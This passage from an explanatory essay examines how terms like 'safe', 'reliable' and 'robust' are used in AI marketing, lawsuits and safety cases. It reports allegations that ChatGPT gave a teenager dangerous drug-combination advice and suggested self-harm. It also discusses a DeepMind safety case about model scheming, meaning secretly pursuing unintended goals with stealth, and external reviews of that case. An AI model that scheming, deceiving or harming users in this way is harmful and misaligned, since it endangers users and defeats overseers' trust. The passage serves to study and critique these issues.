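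The complaint does not show whether any parent took it that way. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's statements when they decided to use ChatGPT, but it does not name a parent who read one and explain what that parent understood. It describes several people who were harmed and focuses on what ChatGPT told them. One is Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who, according to Florida, died after ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine the supplement kratom with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. That answer was wrong, and it used "safe" in the ordinary sense.

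Florida also accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as reliable. It cites advertisements about running a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The marketing text that Florida quotes describes what ChatGPT can do but does not use the word "reliable". An advertisement can show that ChatGPT diagnosed a crop problem once, but a farmer needs it to succeed every time, which can be much less likely. Florida adds that the advertisements do not mention mistakes. OpenAI can answer that a notice below ChatGPT's chat box has warned users about mistakes for years.

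Florida also quotes OpenAI's caveats as evidence against the company. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model "may generate undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes". Florida argues that this shows the company knew about the danger, while OpenAI could argue that it shows the company disclosed it. Both can be right, because the warning reached engineers who read technical reports but not parents who saw the LinkedIn advertisement.

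Some of the allegations don't depend on ambiguous wording. Florida says that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of future AI but gave it 1% or 2%. Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut months of testing for GPT-4o to one week to launch a day before a Google release. If true, this would cast doubt even on the literal claim that the developers built ChatGPT with safety in mind.

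An engineer would ask how often ChatGPT causes harm, because ISO/IEC defines a product as safe if the remaining risk is tolerable. The complaint describes individual tragedies but doesn't estimate how common they are among ChatGPT's millions of users in Florida. In its defective design count, Florida instead applies the test of whether a product performs as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, and argues that no such consumer expects a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm. The choice between these tests could matter more to the result than any dictionary definition of safety. OpenAI may try to avoid the consumer test altogether by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports it has done in three separate suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

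### Eight more states, and OpenAI's answer

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states rely on consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. They want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. The announcement from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, describes the suit as being about the safety of ChatGPT.

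Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, made the accusation most directly: "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". The company also mentioned parental controls and break reminders, and promised to keep adding safeguards.

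Bird and OpenAI mean different things by safety. For Bird, a safe chatbot does not do such things, which is the absolute sense that standards writers expect the public to understand. OpenAI describes safety as protection that reduces a risk without removing it. In its reply, OpenAI also compares ChatGPT with other AI products, many of which it says lack such protections. A parent could accept that comparison and still find the risk too high.

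But the meaning of "safe" may not decide the case. If ChatGPT often coaches teenagers to hurt themselves, it is unsafe under either meaning, and if it almost never does, the states will struggle to prove that the public faces a serious danger. The difference in meaning would decide the case only if the harm is real but rare enough for an engineer to call it tolerable.

The courts have not yet settled these questions. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned Florida's case to the state courts in September. On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, with the slogan "Stop calling it safe." According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, which is a narrower request than the slogan suggests. A judge who granted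 it might have to decide whether a sentence such as "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is a misrepresentation. The suits could bring out evidence that the complaints lack, such as OpenAI's drafts of its advertisements or research on how parents understood them.

### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. In September 2024 it settled with Texas attorney general Ken Paxton over how it had advertised the software's accuracy. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and that Pieces had announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries.

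According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two limits are equal, so a buyer could not use them to work out how "critical" differed from "severe".

The adjectives matter a great deal. If the severe rate is per summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than

5,400,000 × (1/100,000) = 54

severe hallucinations. If 1% of the summaries also contained some smaller mistake, such as a wrong discharge date, there would be 54,000 of those. The 1% is invented, but it shows how a company could truthfully advertise the lower rate while nurses corrected mistakes every day. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes a much broader definition of hallucination in connection with the settlement, covering any output that is "incorrect or misleading".

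Some readers dropped the word "severe" from Pieces' claim about its "severe hallucination rate". Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG over Product Safety* reports that the company claimed "an error rate of under 1 in 100,000", which a reader would take as a promise of almost no errors of any kind. The state may have broadened the claim first, since Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* describes the state's allegation as concerning an error rate *or* a "severe hallucination rate". None of these accounts describes what a hospital understood when it bought the software.

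Paxton's main objection was that the figures were "likely inaccurate". Checking them would take a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of severe hallucinations is below one in 100,000, someone would have to compare about 300,000 summaries with the patients' records and find no severe hallucinations. Pieces had produced enough summaries for this.

The settlement requires Pieces to explain what its metrics mean and how it calculates them. According to Kelley Drye, the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate them. An explanation would help a hospital that misunderstood "severe", and an audit would help one that doubted the number.

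Pieces paid nothing and denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that this rate was the agreement's "sole focus". It also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement in a press release. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas could cancel it on request after one year. The settlement does not establish whether the rate was false, because Texas did not prove its allegation and Pieces did not have to prove that the rate was accurate.

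### The lowest probability of injury

In October 2018 Tesla wrote on its blog that its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had ever tested. The agency had given the car five stars, its highest rating. Ten days after the post, NHTSA's chief counsel sent Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, a cease-and-desist letter. The letter became public in August 2019 through a freedom of information request (Los Angeles Times, 2019). The dispute was about crash protection, not Tesla's driving software, but it is a rare case in which both sides explained in writing what they thought the claim meant.

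NHTSA compares the risk of serious injury in frontal, side and rollover tests with a baseline of 15% and combines the results into an overall score. Any car with a score below 0.67 gets five stars, so cars that score 0.4 and 0.6, which correspond to risks of about 6% and 9%, get the same rating. According to Green Car Reports, Tesla's lawyers replied that the company had calculated the risks itself from public data. They also argued that carmakers needed a way to distinguish between models when so many had five stars.

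NHTSA's objection was that the scores do not support such a ranking. In a passage that CBS News quotes, its counsel called it "impossible to say" from the frontal results or overall scores whether the Model 3 was safer than other five-star cars. The reason lies in the frontal test, in which a car hits a fixed barrier at 56 km/h. That resembles a collision with another vehicle of the same weight. In a head-on collision between vehicles of different weights, the lighter one changes speed more:

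change in speed of car A = closing speed × (mass of B) / (mass of A + mass of B)

If a 1,200 kg car collides with a 2,400 kg car at a closing speed of 90 km/h, the lighter car's speed changes by 60 km/h and the heavier car's by 30 km/h. A light car can therefore do better than a heavy one in the barrier test but protect its occupants less when the two collide.

Tesla's sentence is defensible if "probability of injury" means the probability in NHTSA's tests, but unsupported if it means the probability on the road. Only the conditions differ between the two readings. NHTSA understood what Tesla had calculated but worried about car buyers. Its guidelines warn that such comparisons mislead them, according to Fox Business' *Cease-and-desist*.

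News coverage gives some evidence that the worry was reasonable. CBS News summarized Tesla's claim as saying the Model 3 was the safest car ever tested, and Fox Business wrote "the safest vehicle in the world". A car can have the lowest risk in three laboratory tests without being the safest in the world, because safety on the road also depends on factors like brakes, tyres and what the car collides with. However, NHTSA had objected to other public statements by Musk and Tesla, and the journalists may have been summarizing those. There is no record of how any car buyer understood the claim.

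NHTSA said it would ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate whether the statements were deceptive. Tesla's claim was still on its website in August 2019. The Drive's *NHTSA Wants Tesla to Stop Telling Customers ‘Misleading’ Safety Information* reports that, according to an official, this was the second notice of its kind to the company.

### Two Federal Trade Commission cases

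In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of exaggerating the accuracy of its software for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy. The FTC said that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing, and that it was 53% accurate in independent tests on general text. Random guessing would be 50% accurate on an even mix of human and AI text.

The FTC alleged that Workado had said it developed the detector with a wide range of text, including blog posts. If so, the company gave bloggers reason to assume that the 98% figure applied to blogs, even if it was true of academic papers. The FTC made its order final in August 2025. Workado had to notify its customers and must have evidence for any future claim about effectiveness.

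The other case concerns Evolv Technologies, whose AI-based scanners screen people entering schools and stadiums. In October 2022 a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed at school with a knife that the scanners had missed. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts and bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about what its scanners detect.

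Unlike in the other cases, an identifiable buyer has commented publicly on this one. James Clayton reported for the BBC in 2023 that Utica's acting superintendent said the district had learned the system was not designed to detect knives. The district had reason to think that "weapons" included knives, as almost anyone would, so the FTC treated the claim as false rather than ambiguous.

Clayton also reported that Evolv's website had advertised "Weapons-Free Zones", then "Safe Zones" and later "Safer Zones". A school could disprove the first claim by finding one knife, but it couldn't test the last without knowing what the zones were supposed to be safer than.

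### How people understand similar words

Researchers have tested how people understand names and labels similar to these claims. In a survey that IIHS published in 2019, Eric Teoh asked 2,005 drivers about driver assistance systems identified only by name. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names, such as "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist". The name alone changed what drivers thought was safe, although all the systems required an attentive driver.

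People can also think official approval means a product is safer than it is. In a survey of 2,944 American adults, reported by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin in 2011, a quarter believed that the FDA approves only drugs without serious side effects. In fact, the agency weighs risks against benefits, as it does for medical devices, and approves some drugs with serious side effects.

A regulator's definitions do not prevent such mistakes if readers never see them. Under EU guidelines, a "common" side effect affects between 1% and 10% of patients, and a "rare" one between 0.01% and 0.1%. In a 2004 British experiment by Peter Knapp and colleagues with 120 patients, those who read that constipation was a common side effect of their medicine estimated its chance at 34% on average. For inflammation of the pancreas, described as rare, they estimated 18%, which is 180 times the top of the official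 range.

Schwartz and Woloshin's respondents thought approved drugs were less dangerous than they are, while Knapp's patients thought the side effects were much more likely than they were. We therefore cannot assume that unfamiliar official language always makes people too trusting. None of the three studies examined what people think "safe", "reliable" or "robust" means on an AI product, or compared engineers and officials with the public. They make it plausible that a parent and an OpenAI engineer understand "safe" differently, but they don't measure how many parents do or whether the difference changes what they let their children use.

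Court records cannot show how many buyers have been misled, because states and agencies usually act after somebody has been hurt or a number looks wrong. If a school misunderstands "robust" and buys the wrong product but never has an accident, it files no complaint.

### The tally

| Case | Is the maker's meaning on record? | Is a reader's understanding on record? | Main issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
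| OpenAI, sued by nine states | Partly, in its definition of safety | Only the states' own reading | How dangerous ChatGPT is, and what OpenAI promised | Undecided |
| Pieces Technologies | Partly | Lawyers' summaries, no hospital's | Whether the rate was accurate | Something else, though "severe" was also unclear |
| Tesla | Yes | Journalists' summaries, no buyer's | Whether test results describe safety on the road | Ambiguity, without proof that a buyer was misled |
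| Workado | Partly, in its account of the training text | No | Accuracy on general text | Something else |
| Evolv | Partly | Yes, a school district's | Whether the scanners detected knives | Something else |

No case meets the whole standard. Tesla's, which was about crash tests, comes closest. Officials made the accusations in all five cases, so none shows a regulator who was misled. Khlaaf and Myers West discuss officials in their account of Task Force Lima, but they do not identify one who accepted a higher risk because of a word.

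## Can a claim be written so that every reader takes it the same way?

The Texas settlement requires Pieces Technologies to explain what its accuracy figures mean. Lawmakers and standards bodies could go further and give "safe", "robust" and "reliable" one fixed meaning each, but they often choose not to, partly for good reasons.

### Why leave a word open?

The EU's AI Act applies to medical devices, recruitment and credit scoring, and a definition of robustness that suited one would probably fit the others badly. Tamponi and colleagues note that defence against adversarial attacks is crucial for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus. Techniques also change faster than laws. A benchmark can become obsolete within months, so a law that named one could soon require a useless test.

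Loose terms can also help people with different aims to cooperate. In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described how a zoology museum at Berkeley worked in the early twentieth century. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how animals adapt to their surroundings. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and trappers wanted money. All of them handled the same specimens and maps. Star and Griesemer called these "boundary objects", meaning things that each group can use in its own way but that all the groups recognize as the same thing. The word "safety" can help a standards committee in a similar way. A lawyer and an engineer who both want "safe AI" can start drafting together, though they may not discover until late in the drafting that they meant different things.

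The museum relied on strict records as well as loosely defined objects. Grinnell made collectors record where, when and in what surroundings they had caught each animal. A trapper did not have to share Grinnell's theory, but an animal without a proper label was of little use to the museum. Assurance claims could work the same way, by combining a loosely defined word with a strict form to fill in.

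### When the maker chooses the test

A vague requirement leaves the choice of test to the party being tested, and Tamponi and colleagues fear this will lead to superficial compliance with the AI Act. They also find the official instructions hard to reconcile. The JRC wants a few general requirements that are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses, which Tamponi and colleagues call "a hardly feasible ambition". Under the checklist for assessing harmonised standards, their mandatory parts should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

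Using a word loosely can also lead people to choose the wrong method. Khlaaf describes teams that borrowed scoring systems from cybersecurity to rank the harms an AI system might cause. Those scores rate weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so they are little use for assessing harm that an AI system does to other people when nobody attacks it. A team that had first asked whether its problem was safety or security would have looked for a different tool.

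These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because open terms are defended mostly for use in laws and committees and criticized mostly for their use in claims. A law can require systems to be robust without specifying to what, as long as someone makes each supplier specify it.

### Stating where a system may operate

SMIRK's designers limited their system to clear daylight, rural roads and speeds up to 70 km/h. Car engineers call a description of such limits an operational design domain. Khlaaf proposes writing one for every AI system, including general-purpose models, and using it to search for hazards.

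Her version has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data or money. Assessors pick one application and work through the combinations. For each hazard, they record what triggers it and what it could do. They rate its severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They then reduce the worst risks, rate them again and repeat until no undesirable risk remains.

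One of Khlaaf's sample entries is a skin cancer classifier whose training images do not properly represent all skin colours. The application is human health, the person affected is the end user, the harm comes from the training data, and the protected characteristic is race. The classifier could miss a cancer on darker skin. Khlaaf rates this 2B, meaning critical and probable.

A general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each application, in the same way that aviation authorities approve a particular design of aircraft rather than vehicles in general. This would stop a developer from using evidence about homework help to support a claim about medical advice. It would also be a lot of work. Khlaaf lists 8 kinds of people, 6 routes to harm, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which gives

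8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384

combinations for a single application, before anyone divides the categories further. "Human health" is also a much vaguer boundary than "up to 70 km/h", and Khlaaf encourages developers to add finer categories of their own.

Khlaaf's paper does not cover how to estimate likelihood, so the likelihood rating B in 2B is a judgement that another assessor could dispute. Operational design domains have been used in automated driving, but for other AI Khlaaf gives sample entries and does not test the method.

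### General standards with local detail

Tamponi and colleagues would keep the general standards but add layers beneath them. The general standards would define shared terms and principles. A standard for each field would list the changes a system must withstand, where they come from and how to reduce their effects. For software that reads CT scans, the list might include changes in scanner model, patient size and radiation dose.

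Beneath these, the European standards bodies would maintain a repository of recommended tests, benchmarks and known limitations. Makers could propose new tests and report their experience with existing ones. The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under an authority's supervision.

Bisconti and Galisai's sector profiles follow a similar idea. The repository would make updates faster, since its maintainers could replace an outdated test without rewriting the standard. But somebody has to keep it current, and Tamponi and colleagues say that the OECD's existing catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI is not up to date.

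The repository could also recreate the problem it is meant to solve, because makers would help write the tests later used on their own products. The standards bodies would have to reject tests that make a product look better than it is. A supplier that claims to have passed "the recommended tests" would also need to give the date, since the list would change.

### A claim, an argument and some evidence

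A safety case has to explain why test results support its claim, not just report them. Dong and colleagues set out a safety case template for systems with machine learning parts. Its top claim is that the system is "acceptably safe", but they immediately replace this because the phrase is "abstract and vague". They claim instead that the system meets a list of requirements, and somebody then has to argue separately that meeting them makes the system safe enough.

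Applied to SMIRK, and greatly simplified, the case looks like this:

- Claim: SMIRK is acceptably safe on rural roads in clear daylight.
  - Argument: it is acceptably safe if it meets the right requirements.
    - Claim: the requirements cover the hazards and keep the risk tolerable.
      - Evidence: the analysis of missed pedestrians and ghost braking.
    - Claim: within 50 metres, it misses at most 7% of pedestrians.
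      - Evidence: it missed 3.2% in the final tests.
    - Claim: within 80 metres, at most 0.1% of images produce a false positive.
      - Evidence: 0.015% did so in the final tests.

A critic can now object to a particular claim. Someone who thinks 7% is too many accepts the test results but disputes the claim that the requirements keep the risk tolerable. The simulated pedestrian who ran towards the car and was hit counts against the same claim. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, and the authors have to answer it or explain why they accept the remaining doubt.

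### Safety cases for frontier models

Engineers normally begin a safety case long before there is anything to test. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, by Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), describes the usual sequence for critical systems. Engineers identify hazards, derive safety requirements from them, write a specification, and build a product that somebody checks against the requirements and the specification. If an engineer notices a new hazard while writing the specification, the team revises the requirements, and it repeats this until nothing more changes.

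Around 2024, AI researchers began to borrow the idea of a safety case for the most capable models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, wrote that there was still "little clarity" about what such cases would look like. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety specialists at the University of York, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that in most proposals since then, developers start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. The safety case for an aircraft engine rests on years of design decisions as well as on tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to the blades. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases for AI to cover decisions throughout development and use too, from the choice of training data to the model's retirement.

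One published outline used evidence to directly support the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel cyberattack", with no argument in between. A test can show that a model failed at certain hacking tasks, but without an argument, a reader cannot tell why it should also fail at all the others. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that exists only to approve a decision the company has already made.

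Feakins and colleagues are right that evidence about development is often missing, but such evidence may prove less about a model than about an engine. An engineer can calculate the stress on an engine blade from its shape. As Khlaaf points out, the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns, not what it will learn. Removing texts about pathogens from the training data is a sensible precaution, but the developer still has to test the model to find out what it has learned.

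OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is a step toward what the York group wants. In September 2026 the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

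In the most closely examined case so far, published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. According to the case, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

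Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months on this argument. They praised it as unusually explicit, but several of its terms had no definition:

| Part of the claim | What the reviewers could not determine |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" | How many deaths or how much damage counts |
| The AI model | Whether it includes tools, long-term memory and guardrails |
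| "Internal deployment" | Whether it means some of DeepMind's teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Purpose of the case | Whether DeepMind used it to decide on deployment or meant it as research |

DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. That view is respectable, but it gave the reviewers no definition to check against, so they had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident.

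Barrett and colleagues then disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind had inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth. They cited two software failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is too small to count as severe under the reviewers' own definition, but the CrowdStrike crash is large enough and refutes the premise as written. Because the crash was an accident, it does not show how easily somebody could do such damage on purpose without getting caught.

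The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth to cause harm in use. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, which may be too strict if DeepMind intended the case as research.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 serves a similar purpose. Anthropic limited it to a few catastrophic risks and argued in one section that its models pose very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had access to some unpublished material and found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) also published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public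 report. In April, Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports.

These reviews are some evidence that writing an argument down helps outsiders find its weak points, but they do not show that safety cases make models safer. Experts disagree about whether they do, according to the forum post *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*. Sceptics worry that safety cases could give false assurance and that companies would take little notice of them.

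### From one missed sign to one missed image

Most of these remedies leave someone else to set the threshold. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) shows how to calculate one. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the scene, a neural network looks for the sign in each image, and a simple rule combines the results.

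Civil aviation guidance sets the highest acceptable probability of a failure according to its severity. A missing warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots should see the sign anyway, and the limit for minor failures is one in 1,000 flight hours. Pai takes the share of this limit allowed for the network and its rule from an earlier safety assessment. That share is a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

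The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot needs three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for recognizing the sign. In this time the network processes 12 images. The system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses seven or more.

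Let p be the chance that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

P(failure) = sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which gives a failure rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000.

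A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. A researcher who saw only the network's 90% recall might call it mediocre, while a buyer who saw only the system's 99.98% might think the network was nearly perfect.

To check the network's miss rate, Pai allows a measurement error ε of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and a probability δ of 0.001 that the true error is larger. The number of independent test images is then

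n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 26,393

This is a cautious figure, and Pai notes that other methods could justify a smaller one.

The calculation assumes that the camera works, the data arrive uncorrupted, nothing nearby resembles a "No Entry" sign, and no earlier processing step alters the images in a harmful way. Pai considers only missed signs and leaves false alarms for later.

The assumption of independence is false, as Pai acknowledges, because images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same. Suppose 2% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in every image, and it misses 8% of the images of all other signs. Its overall miss rate is

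0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08 = 0.098

This meets the requirement of 0.1, but the system misses at least one sign in 50, 100 times the limit of one in 5,000. Pai replies that engineers assume independence only to set the requirements, and must verify the finished system on realistic sequences of images. That answer is sound if they also test the system against the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets the limit takes about 15,000 representative approaches without a missed sign. The 0.1 requirement is useful to the people who train the network, but meeting it cannot replace that test.

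Writing out the derivation also lets others correct it. An earlier analysis of the same system allowed the network to miss 19% of images and required five detections out of 12. With those values, Pai's formula gives a failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

Pai does not yet include robustness. He regards a failure on a blurred or unusual image as a sign that the designers described the inputs badly, and he would count it with all the other failures:

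total miss rate = misses due to lack of robustness + all other misses

If unusual images used 0.03 of the permitted 0.124, ordinary ones could use only 0.094. This would make "robust" a measurable part of a reliability target. The method should work for fog, because how often fog occurs can be measured. It is harder to apply to a person who alters a sign on purpose, since nobody can look up how often that will happen.

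### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a supplier writes, "Our runway sign detector is robust." A version with all five parts might look like this, with invented conditions and evidence:

| Part | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Object | The network and its six-out-of-12 rule, in a system that warns pilots |
| Property | Confirms a "No Entry" sign in time for the aircraft to stop |
| Conditions | Up to 30 knots, day or night, in rain or fog, with a working camera and signs that nobody has tampered with |
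| Threshold | Misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 |
| Evidence | 15,000 recorded approaches at 40 airports, with no missed sign |

The new version prevents several misunderstandings. A researcher who associates "robust" with adversarial examples can see that the claim does not cover them. An engineer can see that the figure applies to the system's warning and not to individual images, and an official can see that nobody has tested the whole aircraft.

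People can still disagree about the evidence. Results from forty airports in Europe may be weak evidence for one in Alaska, where snow covers the signs. People can also disagree about which conditions the claim should cover. Managers of an airport that has had trouble with vandals might want it to include tampering.

Rewriting the claim also does not settle whether one missed sign in 5,000 is tolerable. Dong and colleagues list several principles for deciding what risk is tolerable, and they can give different answers. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and by that standard almost any working alarm would be acceptable at an airport that had none. A British regulator would ask whether reducing the risk further was reasonably practicable, for example by adding a second camera. A pilots' union might reject the threshold because the threshold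 depends on pilots continuing to look for signs, and some may stop once they trust the alarm.

A chatbot developer filling in the same table would have to choose the threshold without guidance like aviation's. In November 2026 the UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the gaps in AI regulation, starting with the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks".
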